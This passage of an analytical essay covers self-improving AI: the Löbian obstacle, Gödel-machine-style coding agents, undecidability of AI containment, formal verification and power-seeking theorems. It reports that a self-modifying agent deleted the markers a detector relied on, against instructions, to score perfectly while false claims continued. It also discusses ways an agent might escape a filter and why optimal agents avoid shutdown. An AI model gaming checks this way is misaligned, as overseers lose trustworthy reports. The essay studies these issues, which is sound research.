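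Even with unlimited time, the machine would have to ignore any improvement it could not prove. Schmidhuber argues that it could still prove some improvements despite Rice's theorem, under which no program can decide a non-trivial property of what arbitrary programs compute. His reason is that the theorem is about functions on infinite domains, while a real machine deals with a limited number of events in a limited life. The machine also needs a proof only about the particular rewrite it has found. Suppose the greatest reward comes from pressing a lever over and over, and the initial program begins with a long set-up phase that earns nothing. A short proof can then show that stopping the set-up and pressing the lever is better.

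In another of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine doubles the speed of a subroutine in its proof searcher. To prove that this is worthwhile, the machine must show that utility is higher with the change than without it, but it doesn't have to calculate either value. A complete proof must also rule out that the faster searcher would merely reach harmful rewrites sooner. The natural argument is that the searcher accepts only rewrites it has proved beneficial, but to use this in a proof, the machine must prove that what it proves is true.

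### The Löbian obstacle

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff isolated this problem in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. An agent "tiles" if it approves the construction of successors like itself, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. In the simplest case, a parent and its successor have the same goal G and reason in the same formal system T, which includes arithmetic. Both follow one criterion of action:

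Take action b only if T ⊢ (b → G).

Building the successor is itself an action, so the parent must prove in T that building it leads to G. The parent knows the successor's code and can try to argue as follows:

1. If the parent builds the successor, the successor will take some action b′.
2. The successor takes b′ only if T proves "b′ → G".
3. Therefore T proves "b′ → G".
4. Therefore "b′ → G" is true.
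5. The successor takes b′, so G comes about.

Line 1 needs an assurance that the successor will do something, which the parent might have if there is a slow but certain method to fall back on. Line 2 follows from the successor's code, and line 3 follows from lines 1 and 2. The difficulty is line 4, which uses an instance of the soundness schema:

Prov(b′ → G) → (b′ → G).

By Löb's theorem, T proves this only if it already proves b′ → G. The parent doesn't know which action the successor will choose, so it needs to prove this for every action the successor might take. It would therefore have to prove beforehand that each of those actions achieves the goal, which would make the successor's judgement unnecessary.

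The parent could avoid line 4 by predicting exactly what the successor will do and checking the proof itself. But a parent that can always do this gains little from a more intelligent successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore require the parent to do without such predictions, a requirement they call the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) restates it as a requirement that trust rest on abstract reasoning about the successor's properties.

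The argument does work if the successor uses a weaker system. Set theory (ZFC) can define the whole numbers and truth for statements about them, so it can prove that the axioms of Peano arithmetic are true and that each rule of inference preserves truth. An agent that reasons in set theory can therefore accept line 4 for a successor that reasons in Peano arithmetic. But this successor cannot approve a successor of its own that also uses Peano arithmetic. It has also lost some of its parent's knowledge, since set theory proves that Goodstein's sequences always reach zero and Peano arithmetic does not. If the parent had a plan that relied on this fact, the successor could not prove that the plan would work.

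We can make the chain longer by starting from a stronger system. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus the soundness schema for Tₙ. An agent that starts with T₅ can approve a successor that uses T₄, which can approve one that uses T₃. After five generations the chain reaches T₀ and has to stop. Starting with T₁₀₀ gives 100 generations, but each successor still has to reason in a weaker system than its parent.

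The most straightforward exact model of a self-improving agent cannot approve a successor that reasons just as well as it does, even though there seems to be no good reason to refuse. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did not claim that this would prevent anyone from building advanced AI. People improve software all the time without proving that every later version will be reliable.

### Ways round the obstacle

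The 2013 draft contains two constructions of an endless line of agents. Each agent can prove that activating the next is justified, and the strength of their reasoning never falls below a level fixed in advance. The mathematician Nik Weaver regards both constructions as clever but nonstandard, and suspects that any solution will be nonstandard unless the problem changes. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) offers another solution, which begins with a simpler difficulty.

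Suppose a machine M may perform some action only after proving a statement A. M builds an assistant that searches for proofs in M's own system and reports when it has proved A. M knows that the assistant works correctly, but the report establishes only that A is provable, and M cannot infer A from that. M has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it already knows that the proof will pass.

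We can solve this by allowing M to act on a proof of Prov(A) as well as on a proof of A, but this change doesn't help with some general statements. Let A(n) be the statement that n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1. M can prove that every A(n) is provable. If n does not encode such a proof, a finite check confirms it, and if n does, the system is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n). But M cannot prove that every A(n) is true, because that would prove its system consistent.

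Weaver therefore adds a new symbol, □, to the system. □A means that A is assertible, that is, that there is a perfect rational justification for A, which need not be a proof in any particular formal system. The axioms include A → □A but omit the converse, □A → A, because it would lead to a contradiction with sentences such as L, which states "L is not assertible". If L were true, it would be assertible by the first rule, which contradicts L, so L is false. With the converse, it would follow that L is not assertible. Since L states exactly this, L would also be true.

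The enlarged system proves that all its theorems are assertible. Löb's theorem does not rule this out, because the system cannot then conclude that they are all true. Weaver then changes the criterion of action so that a proof of □A permits any action that a proof of A would permit. M can now act on its assistant's report and on the general statement, but this means acting on statements it has not proved true. Weaver shows that no false statement of arithmetic is assertible if the original axioms are true, but M cannot prove this condition within its own system.

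A successor that acts by itself is harder to approve than an assistant, because the parent has to endorse all of the successor's future judgements at once. One option is to let the successor think but not act. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean preventing it from changing part of its code.

If the successor must act, Weaver weakens the criterion further. The first agent has to prove only that its action leads to □□…□G, with κ₁ boxes in front of G. The second agent's criterion has κ₂ boxes, where κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, and each later agent's criterion has one box fewer than its predecessor's. A parent can conclude that what its successor proves is assertible, which adds the one box by which their criteria differ. All of the agents can therefore use the same formal system.

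But the κs have no definite values, and the axioms require only that each be one more than the next. Ordinary whole numbers can satisfy any finite number of these axioms if κ₁ is large enough, so the axioms never produce a contradiction. An endless line of agents would need a number from which one can count down forever, and no ordinary whole number allows that.

Too much trust in a successor can also be a problem. In what Yudkowsky called the procrastination paradox, an agent must press a button eventually, but it doesn't matter when. If the agent can prove that its successor will ensure the button gets pressed, it may not press the button itself. If every successor reasons the same way, no agent ever presses the button.

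The computer scientist Bill Hibbard questions whether agents need arithmetic. Löb's theorem applies to systems that can describe their own proofs, which normally means a theory of infinitely many numbers. Hibbard argues that agents in a finite universe can use a finite theory that is both consistent and complete. An algorithm can settle every statement in such a theory, so the Löbian obstacle does not arise.

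I think Hibbard is right that the obstacle is not strictly insurmountable for a finite agent. But checking a successor case by case is intractable even if the successor has only 1,000 bits of memory, and a useful successor would normally have more memory than its parent. The parent therefore needs a short general argument that covers all the cases. The natural way to express that argument is in ordinary arithmetic, where Löb's theorem applies again.

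The obstacle also affects models of rational agents that don't involve self-modification. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) examines several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which researchers use in game theory, computer science and philosophy. In these logics, an agent knows every theorem, knows B if it knows both A and "A → B", and knows what it knows. Once the language can express sentences about the agent's own knowledge, these assumptions are enough to derive Löb's theorem, with "the agent knows" in place of "the system proves".

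But logics of knowledge also assume that whatever an agent knows is true. Löb's theorem then makes every statement provable. Logics of belief drop this assumption, but usually keep the rule that an agent never believes a contradiction. This rule is equivalent to "if the agent believes a contradiction, then the contradiction is true", so by Löb's theorem the logic proves the contradiction. The paper proposes two replacement logics that avoid the problem. Any replacement has to give up at least one of the usual assumptions.

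### Agents that estimate instead of proving

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Suppose a parent agent could achieve its goal by itself with probability 0.6. It estimates that a successor would keep the same goal with probability 0.99 and, if it did, would achieve it with probability 0.9. Building the successor gives a probability of at least 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891, so the parent should build it, even without proving that the successor's reasoning is sound.

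This removes the obstacle but does not show that such an agent would want its successors to resemble it. Demski and colleagues sketch the first results of this kind using updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An agent that follows this theory takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it was in.

The reason for this choice is that many other agents would want to rewrite themselves. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. A policy of paying earns an average of ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45. An agent that decides only after seeing heads will refuse, because by then paying can only lose it $10. Before the toss, it would gain by changing its decision rule. An updateless agent already pays, so it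 has no reason to make this change.

In the later version of the theory, the agent selects a whole policy π at once, choosing the one with the highest expected utility E(u | π). To compare policies with and without self-modification, Demski and colleagues define the effective policy eff(π), which has the same outward behaviour as π but involves no self-modification. Suppose π has a robot rewire itself on Monday so that it will turn left on Tuesday. Under eff(π), the robot only pretends to rewire itself on Monday and still turns left on Tuesday.

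The first theorem needs one assumption, Policy Fairness: if eff(π₁) = eff(π₂), then E(u | π₁) = E(u | π₂). Expected utility therefore depends only on what the agent does, not on how it thinks. The theorem is that the agent never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification. For any self-modifying policy π, the policy eff(π) has the same effective behaviour without self-modification, so by Policy Fairness it has the same expected utility.

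Demski and colleagues are not satisfied with this result. The agent makes all its decisions in one enormous calculation at the start, so it never has to trust a later decision. Real agents have to do some of their thinking as situations arise.

Their second theorem is about Dai's original version, in which the agent chooses only its action for the current observation. Such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to choose between a red and a green button twice. It knows which try it is on, but its memory of the first choice is erased. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that it presses red on the other try, it expects $4 from pressing red and only $2 from pressing green. It may therefore press red both times, although it would earn more by rewriting itself into an agent that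 presses green.

To exclude such cases, the theorem adds a second assumption, Policy Coordination. If some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy π\*, then each of its actions must look at least as good as the action π\* would take. Now suppose that on some observation the agent strictly prefers a self-modifying action. Policy Fairness implies that eff(π\*) is as good overall as π\*, so Policy Coordination implies that the action eff(π\*) takes on this observation is at least as good as the agent's choice. Since eff(π\*) never modifies the agent, this action is a non-modifying alternative, which contradicts the strict preference.

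This argument comes close to assuming its conclusion, because Policy Coordination more or less states that the agent considers its own decisions good. Demski and colleagues make the same criticism and prove a third theorem to address it, in which the agent knows that its later actions will follow the same decision rule but doesn't have to know which actions they will be. The theorem also requires several other strong assumptions. Each self-modification may fix only one later action, and the agent must judge how good its best later action will be before it has found that action. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have thought of it.

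None of the three theorems explains why an agent would improve itself. Policy Fairness removes the usual reason, because under it a rewrite that produced the same actions faster or with less energy would have no value. Omohundro's chess robot has a reason to adopt a better algorithm because it cannot already compute the best move. The theorems do support goal preservation, since a rewrite that led to worse actions by the agent's present goal would lower its expected utility. But there is no such theorem yet for an agent that is uncertain about the results of its own computations. Demski and colleagues conjecture that logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, could be a starting point.

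### Replacing proof with tests

Researchers who build self-improving systems have mostly given up on proof. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) keep Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites its own code, but they test each rewrite on programming tasks instead of requiring proof that it helps. They argue that such proof is impossible in practice because even a change that looks clearly good may not help. For example, a new testing tool can improve one language model's performance but worsen another's.

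The machine starts with a single coding agent, made up of a language model and a small program that lets the model run commands and edit files. At each step, the machine chooses an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The chosen agent reads records of its own attempts at the tasks, proposes a new feature, and adds it to a copy of its own code. If the new version can still edit code, it goes into the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

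Zhang and colleagues ran 80 such steps. On SWE-bench, where an agent fixes reported problems in real Python software, the best score rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Among other changes, the agents learned to edit part of a file instead of replacing all of it, and to make several attempts at a task and select the best.

Keeping the weaker versions helped. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents, so a rule that accepted only immediate improvements would have discarded them. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the latest working version, one bad rewrite made later progress harder. When they had the original agent make all the changes, progress soon slowed, which suggests that the later agents had become better at improving agents.

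The improvements also carried over to other language models. The agents had used Claude 3.5 Sonnet during the run. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead, the original agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the improved agent solved 59.5%.

However, the agents can't change the language model or the outer program that scores them and selects parents. The goal is part of that outer program, so we learn little from the experiment about whether agents preserve their goals.

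Self-improving agents can sometimes change what a test measures. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop the language model from falsely claiming to have run tests. Their detector relied on markers that the agent's code logged whenever it used a tool. One agent got a perfect score of 2 by removing the code that logged the markers, although it had been told not to change them, and the model continued to make false claims. Another agent scored 1.67 without cheating. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and found that this kind of cheating was more common when they left the code visible.

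Requiring proof would not have prevented this. A Gödel machine whose utility function was the detector's score could prove that removing the markers was an improvement, and the rewrite would be optimal by that measure. A proof guarantees only that a rewrite serves the utility function in the axioms, which may differ from what the designers wanted.

Several later systems follow the same approach. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine as an attempt to come closer to Schmidhuber's ideal. It chooses which agent to modify by how well the agent's whole line of descendants performs, not just the agent itself. This criterion resembles the target theorem, which also counts the value of later rewrites. The survey also describes Live-SWE-Agent, which modifies its own tools while working on a task.

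*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changes the evidence an agent uses for a rewrite. Earlier systems generally showed the agent one failed attempt. The Mendel machine can also compare the agent's attempts at different tasks, or two agents' attempts at the same task. Liu and colleagues gave it and the Huxley machine the same language model, the same starting agents and the same budget of 200 test runs. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved. For the last two rows, the machines improved their agents on Polyglot, and Liu and colleagues then tested those agents on other kinds of tasks.

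| Benchmark | Starting agent | Huxley-Gödel Machine | Mendel Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (60 tasks) | 68.3 | 73.3 | 78.3 |
| Polyglot (60 tasks) | 50.8 | 77.9 | 93.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro, after improvement on Polyglot | 16.7 | 13.3 | 26.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, after improvement on Polyglot | 41.7 | 43.3 | 55.0 |

The Huxley machine's agent gained 27 points on Polyglot but did slightly worse than the starting agent on SWE-bench Pro. The test used a small subset of the benchmark, so the drop may be only one or two tasks, but it shows how a rewrite can pass its tests without being a general improvement. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee that an edit is correct either, and warn that a faulty edit can persist in later descendants. They also ran too few independent trials to tell how much the results depend on chance.

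### Whether the drive to self-improve survives

The Löbian obstacle comes from the agent's criterion for acting, not from its goal, so it does not count against orthogonality. But it does restrict self-improvement in an agent that may act only on proof. Although a better successor would be as useful to this agent as to any other, the agent cannot justify building one that reasons in the same system. It can still make improvements it can prove worthwhile, such as the switch to pressing the lever. More time and memory would also let it search for longer proofs, so it may have a reason to acquire resources, provided it can prove that doing so serves its goal.

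An agent that acts on probabilities can weigh self-improvement like any other risk. Suppose a rewrite would make the agent 10% better at achieving its goal, but might replace that goal with one that is worthless by the agent's present standards. If the chance of replacement is 5%, the expected value of the rewrite is 0.95 × 1.1 = 1.045 times that of staying the same, so the agent should go ahead. If the chance is 20%, the figure is 0.88, and the agent should stay as it is until it finds a safer rewrite or a better way to test this one.

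## Deciding in advance what another program will do

A self-improving agent judges programs it wrote itself. But developers may want to judge an AI before they run it, and an agent may have to deal with programs someone else wrote. Several researchers argue from the halting problem that no one can reliably decide in advance what such programs will do, and some conclude that nobody can prove an advanced AI safe.

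### The containment theorem

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) describes a superintelligent machine as a program R that takes the state of the world as input D and acts on the world through its output. To contain R, a control strategy must block it whenever it would harm humans and let it act otherwise. This requires a test, Harm(R, D), that always finishes and correctly reports whether running R on D would harm humans.

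No such test exists. Take any program T and any input I, and write a program HaltHarm with two steps:

1. Run T on I without any contact with the outside world.
2. Run HarmHumans(), a procedure that harms humans and finishes in a finite time.

Step 1 is harmless, and the program reaches step 2 only if T stops. HaltHarm therefore harms humans exactly when T stops on I. If Harm could correctly classify HaltHarm for every T and I, it would solve the halting problem. So no algorithm can decide, for every program and every input, whether running the program will harm humans.

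To apply this to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that R can simulate any program its input describes and that R's language includes HarmHumans(). They make this assumption to answer the objection that developers need to judge only one program. If R runs whatever program is in its input, the question "will R do harm on input D?" is undecidable across all inputs D, even though R itself never changes.

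The definition of containment also requires the test to classify both harmful and harmless programs correctly. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate tests are possible, and conclude that the error rate could be as small as we like but never zero. However, all of the errors could be refusals of harmless programs if the test could answer "don't know" and approved only programs it had proved harmless. Such a test would never approve a harmful program as long as its proofs were sound.

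A monitor can also prevent harm that a predictor fails to foresee. It could run HaltHarm one step at a time and stop it when it reaches HarmHumans(), without first determining whether T would halt. This works because HarmHumans() is a single labelled step. Real harm might come from a series of messages that each look harmless, and a monitor might recognise it too late.

To show how hard the problem is in practice, Alfonseca and colleagues compare it with the search for busy beavers. A busy beaver is a simple machine that writes the most symbols before stopping of any machine with the same number of internal states. In 2021 nobody knew which machine this was even for five states, because about 40 machines seemed to run forever but nobody had proved that they did. If machines this small are so hard to judge, a superintelligence should be harder to judge.

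In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, solved the five-state case by proving that every five-state machine that stops does so within 47,176,870 steps. A computer checked the proof. The general problem is still undecidable, but that did not indicate whether a proof could be found for those 40 machines.

### Designing programs for checking

A month after the paper appeared, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which points out that the result follows from Rice's theorem and so concerns a procedure that must handle arbitrary programs. Engineers usually want to know about a particular program. That may still be possible, just as people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

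CSER also questions the assumption that a superintelligence would run arbitrary programs, since developers could design it not to. A person with pencil and paper can carry out the steps of any program, but people choose which calculations to do, and for reasons. CSER grants that a complex AI may still have unforeseen consequences, because prediction can be difficult in practice even when no theorem rules it out.

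A ban on running arbitrary programs would hamper coding agents, which write and run new programs all the time. It would also be stricter than necessary. A web browser runs whatever scripts a page contains, even though no method can determine for every script whether it will stop. The browser can still prevent scripts from deleting the user's files by giving them no instruction that does so. An agent could likewise simulate any program, provided that nothing in the simulation could trigger a harmful action outside it.

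Melo, Máximo and colleagues turn this into a proposal for building AI in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024, published in a journal in 2025). They assume we already have a judge, a program that takes an input and an AI's output and reports whether the output is acceptable. Whether an arbitrary AI will always satisfy the judge is undecidable, again by Rice's theorem. But developers can start from a few components that provably satisfy it and combine them only in ways that preserve that property. This produces an unlimited number of systems that are aligned by construction, so they argue that alignment should be built into the architecture, not checked for in a finished system.

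Melo and colleagues' simplest example is an ordinary neural network, which performs a fixed number of additions and multiplications and then stops. If its input is L bits long, we can run it on all 2^L inputs and check every output. They suggest that 2^80 steps is tractable. At 10^18 steps per second, roughly the speed of the largest supercomputers, that would take two weeks. But 80 bits hold only ten characters of text, so this method can't check a language model.

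It takes less computation to run the judge on each output as the network produces it and replace any output that fails with a harmless default. The combined system then passes the judge's check on every input. But the guarantee is only as reliable as the judge, and a system that keeps returning the default is of little use.

The difficulty returns when developers put a network in a loop to make an agent. A language model that writes one piece of text stops because its software limits the length, but an agent that repeatedly calls the model may run forever. Melo and colleagues therefore want every agent to reach a final state in a finite number of steps, and they claim that this would make its other properties decidable.

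Knowing that a program always stops is not enough to decide whether it is safe if its inputs can be of any length. Suppose a program takes a number n, runs some other program *a* for n steps, and gives a forbidden output if *a* has stopped by then and a harmless output otherwise. This program always stops, but it gives a forbidden output for some n exactly when *a* stops. Deciding whether it is safe therefore means deciding whether *a* stops, which no algorithm can do for every *a*. A fixed limit on the number of steps makes safety decidable, because the program can then read only a limited amount of input, which leaves a finite number of cases to check. Melo and colleagues also propose such a limit, in the form of a counter.

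They also suggest putting the limit in the agent's utility function, so that running past a deadline carries a penalty larger than any reward the agent could earn. Such an agent would have reason to protect itself until the deadline and then to make sure that it stopped. This exception to the usual drive for survival comes from the goal the designers chose, not from undecidability.

### Programs that rewrite themselves

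A proof about today's program may not hold for tomorrow's version. Gumbau Mezquita, who had argued that no algorithm can certify AI systems in general, extends the argument to systems that modify themselves. Let Φ be a rule that turns any program into its next version and always finishes. Φ preserves safety for a program if the program and its next version are either both safe or both unsafe. Gumbau Mezquita proves that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether Φ preserves safety, given these conditions:

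- A program that never answers anything counts as unsafe, and its next version is unsafe too.
- Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one.
- The behaviour of the next version depends only on the behaviour of the present version, not on how its code is written.

Under these conditions, "Φ preserves safety for this program" is a property of the program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, so Rice's theorem applies to it. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing, and that such a system is no longer general.

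A finite machine can hold only finitely many programs, so it does not meet the assumption that there are infinitely many to judge. As with halting, the obstacle is then the time and memory required. Gumbau Mezquita replies that an agent may move to larger hardware, and judging machines of every size is again undecidable. This too limits a method that must work for every design. For one particular design, a single proof can cover all sizes, as when a programmer proves by induction that a sorting program works on lists of any length.

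The condition that only behaviour matters also fits real self-modifying agents poorly. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, edits the text of its own code. Two programs can behave identically but respond differently to the same edit, since deleting the tenth line might break one but not the other. The theorem does not cover rules about how a program responds to edits, although some of them may be undecidable for other reasons.

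There is a more serious gap between the theorem and the conclusion. Gumbau Mezquita claims that no algorithm can use the knowledge that a program is safe now to decide whether its next version will be safe. But one of his examples contradicts this. In that example, a program is safe if it answers every input, and Φ produces a version that answers input 0 as before and never answers any other input. The example meets all the theorem's conditions. But Φ makes every safe program unsafe, so anyone who knows that the present version is safe also knows that the next one won't be. The undecidability in this example comes only from not knowing whether the present version is safe.

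The claim is true of some other rules. Suppose a program is safe if it answers "yes" to question 0, and its next version will give the same answer to question 0 that the present version gives to question 1. The present answer to question 0 then gives no information about whether the next version is safe, and predicting the answer to question 1 for every program would solve the halting problem. So whether present safety helps us predict future safety depends on how the system changes.

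Developers can also choose a rule that never turns a safe program into an unsafe one. They could let an agent rewrite everything except a filter like the one Melo and colleagues describe. The agent's behaviour could then keep changing forever, while every output still passed the judge. Gumbau Mezquita regards such restrictions as a loss of generality, but the agent loses only the ability to remove the filter. The proof would have to rule out indirect ways of removing it, such as copying the agent to a computer without a filter, which may be the hardest part.

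Gumbau Mezquita also argues that a second AI cannot solve the problem by supervising the first, because a weaker supervisor would miss some violations and an equally general one would need its own supervisor, and so on without end. But Gumbau Mezquita overlooks the difference between finding a proof and checking one. A supervisor that requires a proof with every change needs only a simple proof checker, however intelligent the system that found the proof.

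### Proofs about existing software

Developers have recently used this division of labour on a large scale. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic and its partner Theorem describe how the language model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by feeding programs huge numbers of automatically generated inputs (fuzzing).

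According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, the project first turned existing fuzzing tests into formal specifications. Claude then wrote proofs, which the proof checker Rocq could verify, that the compiled programs met those specifications. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in the widely used library libexpat that let certain inputs overflow a memory buffer.

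EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs about 239 entry points, which are small programs that each pass an input to a library. The proofs show that each program exits normally, without a crash or a memory error, on every input below 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all.

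If we replace HarmHumans() in Alfonseca and colleagues' proof with an instruction that crashes the computer, the same argument shows that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will crash. Yet Claude proved that these particular libraries do not crash. Alfonseca and colleagues had dismissed formal verification because it was available only for highly restricted classes of programs, such as those that schedule trains, but these libraries are ordinary software that their programmers did not design for verification. The limit on input size makes each question decidable in principle, but checking the inputs one by one would be intractable, so the proofs use the structure of the code instead.

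A proof of this kind holds for a mathematical model of the computer, in this case a RISC-V processor running Linux. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, make the general point that a checked proof establishes only that a model meets its specification. They work for a company that sells formal verification, and they think that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the difficult part becomes choosing what to prove. In their example, a developer asked a Claude model to formalise some of Anthropic's own code, which led to 16 bug fixes but did not establish that the code was correct.

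Choosing what to prove is also the main obstacle to a similar proof for an advanced AI. We can define a crash exactly in terms of machine instructions, but nobody has an equally exact definition of harm to humans. A proof would also need a model of the world in which the harm might happen. Melo and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming a judge. Even with both a definition and a model, we could not use the halting problem to determine whether a proof about one particular AI exists.

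### Agents that read each other's code

An agent may also want to predict another agent so it can decide how to treat it. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The table gives the first player's points, and the game is the same for the second player.

| First player's choice | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
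| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

Defecting earns one more point than cooperating, whatever the other player does. Two players who reason this way both defect and get 1 point each, although they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) studies games between programs that can read each other's code before they choose. The programs can't predict each other's choices by running each other, because each would be simulating a simulation of itself and neither would finish. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a program that cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. Two copies cooperate, but adding even a harmless comment to one makes both defect.

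FairBot is more flexible. It searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. If the opponent always cooperates, FairBot soon finds a proof and cooperates. It also cooperates with a copy of itself. This is less obvious, because each copy's decision seems to depend on the other's, so one would expect both searches to fail. Critch reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two copies would do, and all of them got it wrong at first.

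In fact the copies cooperate. Let A be the statement that FairBot cooperates with its copy, and let F be the formal system in which it searches for proofs. Suppose for now that there is no limit on the length of a proof. FairBot's code ensures that if A has a proof, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes A true. F can establish this by examining the code, so

F ⊢ Prov(A) → A.

Löb's theorem gives F ⊢ A, so there is a proof that FairBot cooperates with its copy. Both copies find the proof and cooperate. The same theorem was an obstacle to an agent trusting its successor because the agent could not prove this kind of conditional, whereas FairBot is written so that the conditional is provable.

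A real program has to give up its search at some point. Let FairBotₖ consider only proofs of at most k characters. F can now prove only that a short proof of cooperation leads to cooperation, which is not enough for Löb's theorem. Critch therefore proves a version for proofs of limited length. Write Provₙ(A) for the statement that A has a proof of at most n characters, and let p(k) be a statement about a number k. For any computable function f that grows fast enough:

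If F ⊢ "for all k, Prov_f(k)(p(k)) → p(k)", then for some number K, F ⊢ "for all k > K, p(k)".

For FairBot, p(k) is the statement that FairBotₖ cooperates with its copy, and f(k) is k. The theorem implies that the copies cooperate whenever k is large enough. As k grows, the limit soon exceeds the length of the proof of p(k), because a single proof in F establishes the general statement, and its length is fixed. Applying it to a particular k takes a little more space, mainly to write down k, and even k = 10^100 has only 333 binary digits.

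If F proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. An opponent therefore can't get 3 points, and does best by cooperating and getting 2. Critch extends the result to any two programs that each cooperate if they find a proof that the other cooperates, provided the permitted proof length is large enough and increases sufficiently with the length of the opponent's code. The two programs don't have to be similar or even written in the same programming language.

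However, FairBot sometimes scores lower than it could. Against a program that always cooperates, it gets 2 points when defecting would earn 3. It is also extremely slow if it has to search for a proof by trying every possible text. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10^170 texts of 100 characters, and a useful proof would be much longer. This kind of cooperation is therefore computable, but intractable by exhaustive search. An agent that accepted a proof from its opponent would only have to check it. Whether it searches for a proof or receives one, each player must be sure that the code it reads is the code its opponent is running, which may be difficult to establish between agents that don't trust each other.

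### The agent as judge

The same limits apply when an agent judges itself. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, defines general intelligence relative to a distribution of tasks, a measure of performance and a budget of resources. By an argument like Rice's, no program, including an agent's own, can correctly decide for every agent whether that agent is generally intelligent in this sense. Majumdar concludes that self-improvement schemes make no sense if they rely on the agent to certify its own general intelligence.

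But an agent doesn't need such a certificate to improve. If each task ends within a fixed budget and earns a score between 0 and 1, the agent can average its scores on a random sample of tasks. A standard result in statistics shows that about 38,000 tasks are enough to estimate its true average score to within 0.01 with at least 99.9% confidence. Both this estimate and a proof about the original distribution could be misleading if the agent later faces different tasks.

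These limits don't depend on the agent's goals. If we replace HarmHumans() with a procedure that helps humans, the same proof shows that no algorithm can decide which programs will help. FairBot would play the same way if its points stood for paperclips and its opponent's for games of chess.

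## Power-seeking when the best plan cannot be computed

Limits on computation might still change how an agent pursues its goal. No real agent always finds the best plan, because planning is often intractable and can be undecidable. If the tendency to seek power depended on optimal planning, these limits would weaken it.

### Why optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved theorems about what optimal agents tend to do. They modeled the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which is like the POMDPs in the section on AIXI except that the agent always sees which state it is in. An optimal plan is then always computable, though a model of a real city would have far too many states to go through. A reward function gives every state a number, which the agent receives at each step it spends there. These models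 usually represent shutdown as a terminal state, which the agent can never leave.

The power of a state s is roughly how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V(s) − R(s)].

V(s) is the total discounted reward an optimal agent collects starting from s. R(s) is the reward for s itself, which we subtract because the agent gets it whatever it does next. E averages over reward functions. The factor in front, where γ is the discount rate, turns the total into an average per step.

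Suppose an agent's first move leads either to shutdown or to a junction. From the junction it can go to any of three end states, A, B or C, and stay there for good. Each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 100. Shutdown has a power of 50, the average of one draw. The junction has a power of 75, the average of the highest of three draws.

The main theorem doesn't depend on this distribution. It considers all the ways of reassigning a reward function's numbers to different states. Suppose the agent wants the highest average reward per step in the long run, and let D and D′ be two sets of long-run behaviours it can reach. The theorem has two conditions:

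- D contains a copy of D′, meaning that swapping some pairs of states turns every behaviour in D′ into one in D.
- No other behaviour that could be uniquely best visits any state that D or D′ uses.

Then, for any reward function, at least as many of the reassignments favour D as favour D′.

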